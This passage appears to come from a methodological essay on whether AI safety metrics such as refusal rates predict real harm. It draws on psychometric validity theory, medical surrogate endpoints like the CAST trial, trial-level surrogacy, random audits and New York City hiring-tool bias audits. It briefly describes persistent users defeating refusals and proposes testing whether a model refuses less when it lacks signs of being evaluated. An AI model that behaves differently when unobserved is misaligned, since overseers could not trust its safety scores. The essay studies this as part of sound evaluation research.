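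**Generalization.** A new random draw from the same bank of requests would test part of this step. A better study would also paraphrase and translate the requests, and send each one many times. A single run can't distinguish a chatbot that always answers the same nine requests from one that has a 3% chance of answering any request on each try, because both can score 97%. The second chatbot is much worse at stopping a persistent user, who would succeed within 20 tries with probability $1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$.

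Researchers could test whether refusal rates predict misuse by real users by giving skilled testers several hours with each of a few dozen chatbots and checking whether the ones with higher refusal rates were harder to misuse. They could also look for successful misuse in logs of real conversations, if companies allowed it.

Yu and colleagues' exposure formula, which multiplies the failure rate by how common a type of request is, takes a step in this direction. It still assumes that a chatbot fails as often on real requests as on test prompts. Their table of results for Claude 3 Haiku also contains an error that changes its message. Two of its four rows don't follow from the formula:

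| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Printed exposure per million queries | Exposure by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 11,500 | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 1,200 | about 9,000 |

Swapping the two shares of real queries in the formula gives the printed results. If the shares in the table are correct, sexual content produces about six times as much exposure as violence, but the printed results show violence producing almost ten times as much as sexual content. A regulator who relied on the printed results would probably prioritize the wrong category.

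The best way to test whether a safety score predicts real harm would be a randomised trial. Volunteers would attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, some with a chatbot that complies, some with one that refuses and some with only a search engine. If the group with the compliant chatbot did no better than the group with the search engine, refusing such requests would prevent little harm. Yu and colleagues similarly note that cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to real outcomes.

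The decision step is the weakest for the hospital. Its patients are more likely to get bad advice about their medication than to ask for help building a weapon, and a test of whether the chatbot refuses dangerous requests provides almost no evidence about the quality of that advice. The hospital would need a pilot in which clinicians check the chatbot's advice to patients and look for questions it wrongly refused to answer.

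A single pass mark also lets success in one area make up for failure in another. If the 300 requests cover 15 kinds of harm with 20 requests each, all nine failures could be of one kind. The chatbot would have complied with 45% of those requests and still passed with 97% overall. Messick noticed a similar gap in Kane's example of a mathematics placement test, where a total score lets students offset weakness in some algebra skills with strength in others. For this step, researchers would ask experts which kinds of failure are bad enough to need their own pass marks.

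Studies of scoring and generalization are the easiest to run and to write into a standard. Kane cites an explanation for why test researchers spend so much more time on reliability than on validity: the mathematics is more rigorous, the work needs only data from the test itself, and it involves less subjective judgement. All three reasons apply to AI. But a standards body that followed Kane's advice would spend most of its validation budget on whether the score predicts real misuse and is relevant to the proposed deployment.

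### How AI benchmarks measure up

Yu and colleagues' review is the most relevant evidence on safety metrics. They classified 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk each covers, how each quantifies risk and how each connects its measurements to the world. To sort the risks, they used a grid based on whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it:

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
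|---|---|
| Known and understood, such as familiar types of jailbreak | 170 |
| Anticipated but not yet well understood | 33 |
| Documented elsewhere but neglected in safety testing | 5 |
| Unforeseen | 2 |

Of the 210 benchmarks, 81% test only known risks with predetermined triggers. A benchmark for known jailbreaks can be valid for a claim about known jailbreaks, but its results don't support a claim about safety in general. Benchmark developers don't do enough to prevent people from using results that way. They list the excluded risks for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%).

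The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of outcomes in two categories, such as harmful and harmless. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. This matters for the decision step because a pass rate that ignores severity counts an insult and a recipe for nerve gas as equally bad. Yu and colleagues caution that their exact counts are indicative because they come from manual coding, but many benchmarks would have to be miscoded for a majority to distinguish severity.

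The expert review by Bean and colleagues covers language-model benchmarks in general, and only 8.1% of the papers it examined concern alignment. It found that 53.4% of papers present evidence of construct validity, but this figure is probably generous because it counts authors' suggestions that their design better captures what users want. Fewer papers provide more demanding evidence. About 35% compare their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which is a first step toward convergent evidence, and 31% compare it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks.

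The reviewers also had trouble agreeing. Two of them coded each paper in a random sample of 46, and their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.524. The percentages are therefore rough, perhaps partly because people interpret "evidence for construct validity" differently.

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping imperfect benchmarks and making smaller claims from them. For example, if an AI system does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, that is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. Textbook accuracy is a criterion, which people can measure directly. Reasoning is a construct, and the claim about it needs much more support. Salaudeen and colleagues think that much of the earlier work on validity in AI, which they trace back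 to Jacobs and Wallach (2019) among others, concentrated on conditions for perfect measurement that are far from practice.

This seems right for most of the benchmarks above. The evidence can support the claim "Refuses 97% of direct, single-turn requests from this bank." It's less clear that certificates will contain such modest claims, because a customer who wants to know whether a product is safe won't find them very satisfying.

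According to Salaudeen and colleagues, Chouldechova and colleagues (2024) and Wallach and colleagues (2025) criticise machine-learning evaluations for confusing the step of turning a vague background concept into an explicit definition with the step of finding a way to measure what was defined. The distinction comes from Adcock and Collier's account of measurement in political science.

Attack success rates, the share of attacks that get a model to misbehave, show why the first step matters. For the chatbot with a 3% chance of complying on every try, a company that counts single tries will report a rate of 3%. A company that counts an attack as successful if any of 20 tries works will report 46%. Both measured correctly, but they defined success differently, so comparing their figures would not show which company's chatbot is safer.

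### Whether the theory transfers to models

The basic logic of deriving predictions from an interpretation and checking them doesn't seem to depend on what is being tested, although Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as a "postulated attribute of people". Messick's version is broader and allows scores to describe objects and institutions, such as the quality of artistic products or a school's dropout rate.

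Tests written for humans rely on facts about humans that may be false of models. Bean and colleagues point out that a mathematics exam for students without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on it and still struggle with larger numbers. Human exams also rarely ask the same question in several phrasings, but small changes in wording can alter a language model's answer.

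Psychology's statistical methods may also transfer poorly to AI. Psychologists can often recruit hundreds of people, but an AI researcher may have only 20 models to compare. A correlation of 0.60 across 20 models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.82, even if the models are independent, and they usually aren't, since several may come from the same company or be trained on much of the same data. Correlation tables like Campbell and Fiske's will often be too noisy to show whether a metric is valid.

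Researchers can do experiments on AI models that they couldn't do on people. They can send one model the same request a thousand times, change a single word, or train a copy to be dangerous and see whether its safety score falls. Cronbach and Meehl considered experimental intervention more powerful than repeating a test later. One of their examples compares people's scores when told to answer truthfully with their scores when told to impress an employer. Researchers could similarly give a model the same dangerous requests with and without signs that it is being tested. If the model refused less often without those signs, its safety score would be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

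These experiments would also help meet Borsboom's demand for causal evidence, so validation may be easier for some AI metrics than for personality tests. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* finds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. A standards body that borrows a well-known human questionnaire to test a chatbot can't assume that anyone has properly validated it even for humans.

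## Surrogate endpoints in medicine and their use for AI evaluation

Drug trials often rely on surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure in place of strokes, because the real outcome may take years to appear. Some surrogates have proved reliable, but others that looked just as convincing have not. In the 1980s, doctors relied on one of these when they gave heart patients drugs that made some of them more likely to die.

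### The CAST trial

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. By the 1980s doctors had good reason to think that suppressing these beats would save lives. The mechanism was plausible, since extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is usually fatal without treatment. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, also describes earlier studies in which more frequent extra beats correlated with a higher risk of death, regardless of how well patients' hearts pumped.

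Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, effectively suppressed extra heartbeats. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, had approved them for life-threatening arrhythmias and for some milder ones with symptoms, but doctors also widely prescribed them to suppress benign extra beats. Their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989, though nobody had yet shown that the drugs helped patients live longer.

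The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was designed to show that suppressing arrhythmias after a heart attack would reduce deaths. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none.

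Every patient first took one or more of the study drugs openly while doctors used a portable heart monitor to check whether the extra beats went away. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and a drug had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them (75%). The investigators randomised only those 1,727 to receive either the drug that had worked or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The trial therefore tested the surrogate under favourable conditions, because a drug had already suppressed the extra beats in everyone who was randomised.

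The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Patients on the drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). At the placebo group's rate, about 22 of them would have died, so the drugs probably killed around 34 people in the trial. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. They continued with a third, moricizine, but in a follow-up trial 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on it, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

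Doctors had understandably not noticed the harm. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 90% of patients on the drugs were alive after a year, compared with 95% of those on placebo. A doctor treating 20 such patients with the drugs would have lost two in a year instead of one. Heart patients often die anyway, and the monitor showed that the treatment was working.

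Anyone relying on the surrogate would also have missed a treatment that helped. Maloney notes that beta blockers improved survival in patients with arrhythmias after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats.

### Why a correlated marker can mislead

In a 1996 article in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Fleming and DeMets warned that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". University of Washington lecture slides reprint their diagrams. In the most favourable one, the disease leads to the surrogate, the surrogate leads to the outcome, and the treatment acts on the surrogate. The other diagrams show how a surrogate can fail:

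- The disease causes both the marker and the outcome, but the marker doesn't cause the outcome, so changing it does no good.
- The disease does harm in several ways, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the marker.
- The treatment helps in a way that the marker doesn't register, so a trial that measures only the marker misses the benefit.
- The treatment has effects of its own, unrelated to the disease process.

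Heart damage can cause both extra beats and sudden death, and this shared cause is enough to make the two correlate. The drugs tested in CAST reduced extra beats, but they also had a separate effect that made sudden death more likely. Doctors had evidence of the correlation and of the drugs' effect on the beats, but neither was evidence about this separate effect. The investigators couldn't establish how the drugs killed people. One possibility is that they turned harmless extra beats into lethal rhythms, which was already a recognised risk of such drugs.

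Something similar could happen with a refusal test. Careless developers may produce chatbots that score badly and are easy to misuse, so that scores and misuse correlate across companies. But a developer who raises a chatbot's score by adding a keyword filter might not reduce misuse, because users may avoid the keywords.

In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) describe another complication, which they consider arguably the most important: doctors see the surrogate and react to it. If a breast tumour hasn't disappeared by the time of surgery, the doctor may prescribe more aggressive treatment afterwards. A drug that clears fewer tumours can then have the same survival as a better one, because more of its patients got the extra treatment. The surrogate then looks useless in the data even if clearing tumours does save lives.

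This could matter for AI too. A hospital might have clinicians check every answer from a chatbot with a mediocre safety score, but let a high-scoring chatbot talk to patients unsupervised. If both chatbots did the same amount of harm, the score might still have been a good measure of how much supervision each one needed.

### Prentice's criteria and trial-level surrogacy

In *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, Buyse (2011) credits the statistician Ross Prentice with the first formal definition of a surrogate, published in 1989. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. In the usual version of Prentice's criteria, the treatment must affect both $S$ and $T$, $S$ must be informative about $T$, and

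$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

The equation means that once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they got doesn't help you predict the outcome any better. The treatment's whole effect has to pass through the surrogate. Extra heartbeats fail this test, because patients on the drugs had fewer of them but died more often. If the drugs affected survival only through extra heartbeats, that could happen only if the extra beats were protecting people.

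The equation is hard to confirm in practice. A trial may find no leftover effect of treatment only because the trial is too small. Statisticians have also tried to estimate how much of the treatment's effect passes through the surrogate, but Buyse and colleagues say this has proved difficult and that causal methods for it need untestable assumptions. Buyse also thinks Prentice's definition may have made people too pessimistic about whether any measurement could qualify as a surrogate.

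Buyse, Molenberghs and other statisticians developed an alternative that uses many randomised trials. For each trial $i$, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, $\alpha_i$, and its effect on the real outcome, $\beta_i$. In its simplest form, the analysis then fits a line through the pairs:

$$\beta_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \alpha_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The trial-level $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $\beta_i$ that the line explains. If it is close to 1, researchers can predict a new treatment's effect on survival from its effect on the surrogate. This condition, called trial-level surrogacy, requires only that the prediction works, so the surrogate need not be on the causal path.

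Buyse and colleagues report these results for cancer:

| Surrogate and outcome | Trials (patients) | Trial-level $R^2$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour gone by surgery, for survival without relapse or progression (breast cancer) | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) |
| Survival without recurrence, for overall survival (HER2-positive breast cancer) | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |
| Survival without progression, for overall survival (colorectal cancer, earlier trials) | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) |
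| The same pair in a later analysis | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) |

The top row is the most useful warning for AI evaluation. Patients whose tumours had disappeared by the time of surgery relapsed, progressed or died at less than half the rate of other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). A doctor could reasonably use that to advise a patient. But how much a *drug* raised the share of patients whose tumours disappeared barely predicted how much it delayed relapse. Some patients probably had cancers that were easier to treat, and they did well on both measures whichever drug they got.

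The second row shows how much time a good surrogate can save. It took about six years for 20% of these patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die, so using the surrogate could halve the length of a trial. Even for this surrogate, the analysis left out one outlying trial.

One surrogate endpoint in colorectal cancer looked nearly perfect at first but later became mediocre. Buyse and colleagues use it to illustrate how new treatments can weaken a surrogate, since doctors gained effective drugs to give patients after their cancer had progressed. The earlier estimate may also have been too high, because it came from ten fairly small trials. Either way, a validated surrogate may not stay valid, and AI models and the ways people use them change much faster than cancer treatment does.

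The distinction between predicting an outcome and predicting a treatment's effect matters more now that researchers use AI predictions as surrogates in medical trials. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, give the example of a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram. The model might be very accurate for untreated patients but would still miss the benefit of a drug that lowers the risk without changing the electrocardiogram. Researchers can't detect this error without data on what happened to treated patients.

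### Approval on unproven surrogates

Validating a surrogate takes years, which patients with fatal diseases may not have. The FDA's accelerated approval programme, which grew out of the HIV epidemic in 1992, is a compromise. The FDA can approve a drug for an unmet medical need because of its effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit, as Inside Precision Medicine's *Most cancer drugs granted accelerated approval do not improve survival* explains. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial. Depending on the results, the approval either becomes a regular one or is withdrawn.

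The record so far depends on which approvals one counts. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 years of accelerated approval trends timelines and impact* covers all diseases. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports on a study of drugs and vaccines for conditions other than cancer. Oncology Nursing News (2024) reports on cancer drugs approved since 2013 with more than five years of follow-up.

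| Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases (344) | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| Not cancer (50) | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| Cancer, over five years' follow-up (46) | 63% | 22% | 15% |

Many of the unresolved approvals are recent, so the cancer drugs with long follow-up probably give the best idea of final outcomes. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) cites an analysis of approvals from 1992 to 2021 in which half had converted, in a median of 3.2 years, which excludes drugs still awaiting conversion. For the non-cancer products, AJMC gives a median of 4.64 years from approval to the manufacturer's planned date for submitting its confirmatory trial.

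The conversion rate also overstates how often the drugs turned out to help. The FDA converted 29 of the 46 cancer drugs to regular approval, but 26 of the 46 showed no clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, so at least nine were converted without showing a benefit. This is possible because confirmatory trials can also use surrogates. Ten of the 19 conversions outside cancer rested on surrogate measures, and in seven of the 19 the confirmatory trial used the same endpoint as the original trial. A researcher quoted in Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) says that most confirmatory trials of cancer drugs depend on surrogates, many of them unvalidated.

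Withdrawal has mostly depended on the manufacturers. *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals* (2026) finds that manufacturers requested 92% of withdrawals. It also finds that 8% of all accelerated approvals were withdrawn because the drug lacked clinical benefit, 3% because nobody ran the confirmatory trial and 2% because of safety concerns.

Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. According to iMedic's *FDA Accelerated Approval Faces Transparency Crisis*, the act strengthened the FDA's power to speed up the withdrawal of drugs that fail to show a benefit. It also lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, and manufacturers must now report on the trial's progress about every six months. It is too early to say how much these changes help, since confirmatory trials for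 most drugs approved under the new rules have had little time to finish.

These failures have to be weighed against the benefit of getting good drugs early. ICER cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. That is an average of about three and a half months per patient, though the gains were surely uneven.

The programme's best success was with HIV. Early approvals relied partly on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, but these counts proved unreliable. In a large European trial in the early 1990s, starting the drug zidovudine sooner raised patients' counts but didn't improve their survival. Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, was much more reliable. In trials of drug combinations, treatments that greatly reduced viral load also prevented AIDS and death, and the FDA came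 to accept viral load as grounds for regular approval.

Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, is the most disputed case. The FDA approved it in June 2021 because it removed amyloid plaques from the brain, though only one of its two large trials had suggested that it slowed mental decline. According to IntuitionLabs, the approval ended in November 2024 after its manufacturer, Biogen, discontinued the drug and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so nobody found out whether it worked. Another drug that removes amyloid, lecanemab, received regular approval in July 2023 after a trial found that it modestly slowed decline. This makes it more plausible that removing amyloid helps, but one drug's success can't establish how well amyloid removal predicts the effects of other drugs.

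Accelerated approval labels the surrogate as unproven and requires someone to check it, which is more than some other uses of surrogates require. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports that most FDA approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogate endpoints.

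### Trial-level surrogacy for AI

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the statisticians' test to AI products. Schultzberg works at Spotify, where the usual way to check a change is an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. These tests are slow. A team that has changed a model's instructions would like to run a quick offline evaluation and release the change if the score goes up. Schultzberg asks when that is safe, and separates four claims that people might make in calling an evaluation valid. The examples in the last column apply them to refusal tests:

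| Level | What researchers compare | Example for a refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Single replies | The judge and human experts agree on whether a reply was a refusal |
| Cross-system | Different models | The test ranks chatbots in the same order as human experts do |
| Unit | Users within one experiment | A new safeguard affects a user's outcome only through the score measured for that same user |
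| Trial | Changes to a system | Safeguards that raise the score more also reduce misuse more |

Researchers who validate AI evaluations usually collect evidence for the top two rows. Agreement statistics such as kappa and alpha belong in the first row. A team deciding whether to release a change needs evidence for the last row, because it has to predict the change's effect.

Prentice's condition applies at the unit level. Schultzberg proves that a score can satisfy it in every experiment without being a good guide across experiments, and that the reverse is also possible. To illustrate the first case, suppose a series of changes each raise the score by either 1 or 2 points. In each experiment the change affects users only through the score, so Prentice's condition holds exactly. But for half of the changes a higher score is good for users, and for the other half it is bad. Each change moves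 the outcome by +1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of how much it raised the score. A team that knew the score had risen would still not know whether users were better off.

Conversely, a score can be a perfect guide to which changes to release and still fail Prentice's condition. Suppose that every change improves the outcome by exactly as much as it improves the score, but each user's own score is noisy. Knowing whether a user had the new version then helps predict that user's outcome even when that user's score is known, so the condition fails. These examples are artificial, but they show that one kind of evidence can't substitute for the other.

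#### Estimating the relationship

To estimate trial-level surrogacy, a team needs a log of past changes with two numbers for each, the effect on the score and the effect on users. Both contain noise, which weakens the observed relationship in the way the attenuation formula describes. In Schultzberg's running example of a customer-support agent, the reliability of the measured effects is 0.8 for the score and 0.5 for the outcome, and the true $R^2$ is 0.6. The team would observe

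$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

(There are no square roots because $R^2$ is already a squared correlation.) A team that saw 0.24 might give up on a fairly good evaluation. If it knows how noisy each measurement is, it can correct the estimate by subtracting the noise. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the estimate was on average 0.37 too low before correction and 0.03 too high after it.

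Based on the corrected figures, if the support-agent team will accept at most a 10% chance that a released change fails to help users or makes things worse, it should release changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 percentage points, drop those that lower it by at least 3.02, and run an A/B test on the rest. The team would then release 14% of changes and drop 6% without an experiment. The other 80% would still need one, even though an $R^2$ of 0.6 is higher than that of many cancer surrogates.

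Errors by an AI judge can make an agent look better or worse than it is. In Schultzberg's example, the judge recognises 90% of good replies from the old version of the agent but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because it scores the new style lower. A real improvement of 2 points then appears as a decline of 0.25 points, and adding more test questions doesn't correct the error.

The second comes from mixing different kinds of change. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes in which the score does not predict the outcome ($R^2 = 0$ in each). One group has higher average effects on both, so pooling the two produces an $R^2$ of 0.81. Comparisons across models are especially prone to this error. If newer chatbots refuse more dangerous requests and are misused less than older ones, refusal scores and misuse could be very strongly correlated across generations, but this would not show that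 a company can reduce misuse by raising its current model's refusal score.

#### The Upworthy test

Schultzberg tried the method on data from Upworthy, a media site that ran thousands of randomised tests of its headlines. After exclusions, including tests from a period when the randomisation had failed, 183 headline changes remained. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked.

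Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 for the change in score and 0.74 for the change in clicks. The corrected $R^2$ was 0.023. To be released without an experiment, a new headline would have had to raise the clarity score by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule required an A/B test for all 183 changes.

This result is weak evidence of how good AI evaluations are in general, because Schultzberg chose a score that measures something different from the outcome, and a headline that withholds the point may well get more clicks. The test does show that the rule works sensibly when the score is worthless, since it calls for experiments instead of releasing changes. The analysis of individual headline types included only 9 to 27 changes per type, too few to establish a relationship or rule one out.

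### Random audits

Once a team starts releasing changes based on the score alone, it stops running experiments on those changes and loses the data that would show whether high scores still lead to good outcomes. It continues to learn about changes with middling scores, but those results could stay the same even if high scores stopped leading to good outcomes. Schultzberg proves that the remaining data are compatible with any failure rate among the released changes, from zero to 100%.

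The remedy is to pick some of the high-scoring changes at random and test them anyway. The selection has to be random because the changes that attract complaints, or that the team already doubts, aren't representative of what the team releases. An audit needn't delay a release, because the team can give the change to most users and keep a small group on the old version for comparison.

Schultzberg simulated what happens when developers find ways to raise the score that don't help users. From the seventh period, the biggest improvements in the score began to bring worse outcomes. Without audits, the team went on releasing about 19 changes per period, of which 31% were harmful instead of the promised maximum of 10%. A monitor using only the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. With audits of 40% of the releases, a similar monitor detected it in 96% of runs, typically three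 and a half periods after it began, and the number of harmful releases over the rest of the run fell from 59 to 23. An audit rate of 40% is high, and the best rate for a real product depends on how many changes the team releases and how bad a mistake would be.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) found that drugs prescribed to suppress extra heartbeats increased deaths. The extra deaths had been almost impossible to see until treated patients were compared with a random group of untreated ones. Similarly, a scheme that certified any chatbot with a refusal rate of at least 95% could keep using that metric for years after it stopped working if nobody studied what happened after certification. To check the metric, a regulator could select certified chatbots at random and have skilled testers spend several days trying to misuse them, or examine how people had misused them in practice.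 It should probably do the same for a few chatbots that failed certification, since a bad metric can also keep useful products off the market.

### Where the analogy fails

For common outcomes, AI researchers can run trials much as doctors do. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a randomised trial in which members of the public used chatbots to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. The models identified the condition 95% of the time when given the full details in a single prompt. When people had to describe the problem and interpret the answers themselves, they identified it 34% of the time, no better than people without a chatbot.

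Raman and colleagues traced part of the gap. Accuracy fell to 83% with questions that patients had written and to 64% when the conversation took several turns. Better benchmarks could capture both drops. They attribute the last 30 points, from 64% to 34%, to what people did with the advice, which no benchmark of the model alone can measure. That figure is what remained after the other two steps, so it may include other differences. Still, the hospital in the earlier example should want a trial like this before it lets a chatbot advise patients.

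They also describe a surrogate that failed in an AI trial. Health workers who had a chatbot's help rethought their diagnoses and rated the notes they had written with it more favourably, but they didn't get better at testing the patients who needed it.

Many of the harms that safety metrics address are too rare for trials of this kind. CAST could detect a difference with 1,455 patients because 3% of the placebo group died within ten months. Suppose a chatbot contributes to serious harm in one conversation per million, and its developer wants to know whether a new safeguard halves that rate. By the usual statistical standards (80% power and a 5% significance level), a trial would need roughly 47 million conversations in each group. The developer would also have to learn of every case of harm, most of which would happen elsewhere, after the conversation ended.

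Researchers can't wait for a catastrophic outcome to find out whether a safety metric predicts it. Accelerated approval works tolerably well because a mistake harms a limited number of people before the drug is withdrawn. Even one attack with a biological weapon would be unacceptable, and a developer can't take back model weights it has published for anyone to download. Researchers can run randomised trials with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, but the stand-in is another surrogate. These trials are still worth running, although they leave a safety metric in the same position as a cancer drug whose confirmatory trial measured tumour shrinkage again.

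Trials of heart drugs also benefit from having death as an outcome, since doctors may dispute its cause but not that it happened. It is harder to agree on whether a chatbot's reply was hateful, manipulative or bad for someone's mental health. Even experts may disagree, as the psychiatrists do in Caban's example. Researchers can't begin to test trial-level surrogacy for such harms until people agree on an outcome to count.

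A certificate also serves a different purpose from a drug trial. Trial-level surrogacy means that a change in the score predicts a change in the outcome. If it held for refusal rates, a developer could infer that a safeguard that raised the rate from 90% to 97% had reduced misuse. But to decide whether a chatbot at 97% is safe enough, the hospital would need to know how much misuse remains at that score.

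The biggest practical obstacle is the lack of a public collection of past trials that pairs the effects of AI safeguards on a safety score with their effects on real harm. Buyse and colleagues had between 8 and 22 trials for each cancer surrogate, and the resulting intervals were often wide. Schultzberg's simulations suggest that a team making automatic decisions needs far more. With a target of 5% harmful releases, the rule estimated from 100 past changes missed the target in 20% of simulated cases, compared with 6% when it was estimated from 400. Internet companies can collect that many because they constantly run A/B tests and count clicks or resolved complaints.

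Even a large collection would help only if the next change resembled the past ones. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper. A new generation of models may be more like a new class of drug, where doctors wouldn't trust the old surrogate without checking it again.

Developers could start with harms that are common enough to count, such as successful attempts to get a chatbot to write scam messages. Each time they changed a safeguard, they could keep a random group of users on the old version and record how much the change affected both the refusal score and confirmed misuse. After a few dozen changes, they would have a first estimate of whether the score predicts misuse for scams, but they would still be guessing about whether the same relationship held for weapons.

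## New York City's bias audits and the impact ratio

Hiring software makes many decisions that leave a record, so its effects should be easier to count than misuse of a chatbot. In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision-making software. Its Local Law 144 covers tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions, and the city's rules define the impact ratio that auditors must compute.

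### What the law requires

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and enforces them, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

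Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the calculation. If the tool decides who advances, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who advance. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest rate of any group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{highest group's selection rate}}$$

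If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, but may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied. Failing to publish is a violation even if the ratio is 1.0. The law also gives no guidance on what to do about a low ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply.

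If a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another, the impact ratio is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 1.09, so the difference could be chance. The ratio can also be close to 1 when most applicants pass, even if rejection rates differ greatly. For example, if 98 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women pass an early screening, the women's ratio is 0.92, but the screening rejected five times as many women as men.

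### Scores above the median

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cutoff. For these tools, the city's rules replace the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Gerchick and colleagues call this choice unrealistic because employers seldom have a reason to set their cutoffs at the median.

Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 18 of them are men, the selection rates are 0.18 for men and 0.02 for women, and the women's impact ratio is 0.11. This can happen when men's scores are more spread out than women's, which puts more men at both the top and the bottom.

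That example is extreme, but small differences between groups also grow as the cutoff rises. Suppose instead that the scores of two equally large groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the men's average is higher by a fifth of a standard deviation:

| Who advances | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|
| Top half, as in the city's rule | 0.85 |
| Top 10% | 0.70 |
| Top 1% | 0.59 |

An employer with hundreds of applicants for one vacancy would publish a ratio of 0.85, although the ratio that matters to its applicants is closer to 0.6. The median has a practical advantage because it lets an auditor combine data from employers with different cutoffs. Gerchick and colleagues propose that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores, which would keep that advantage and let applicants see the disparities near the top.

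### The step the city left out

The impact ratio is much older than AI hiring tools. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, four federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many workplace civil rights laws. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". In the 50-and-40 example, the women's rate is exactly four-fifths of the highest rate.

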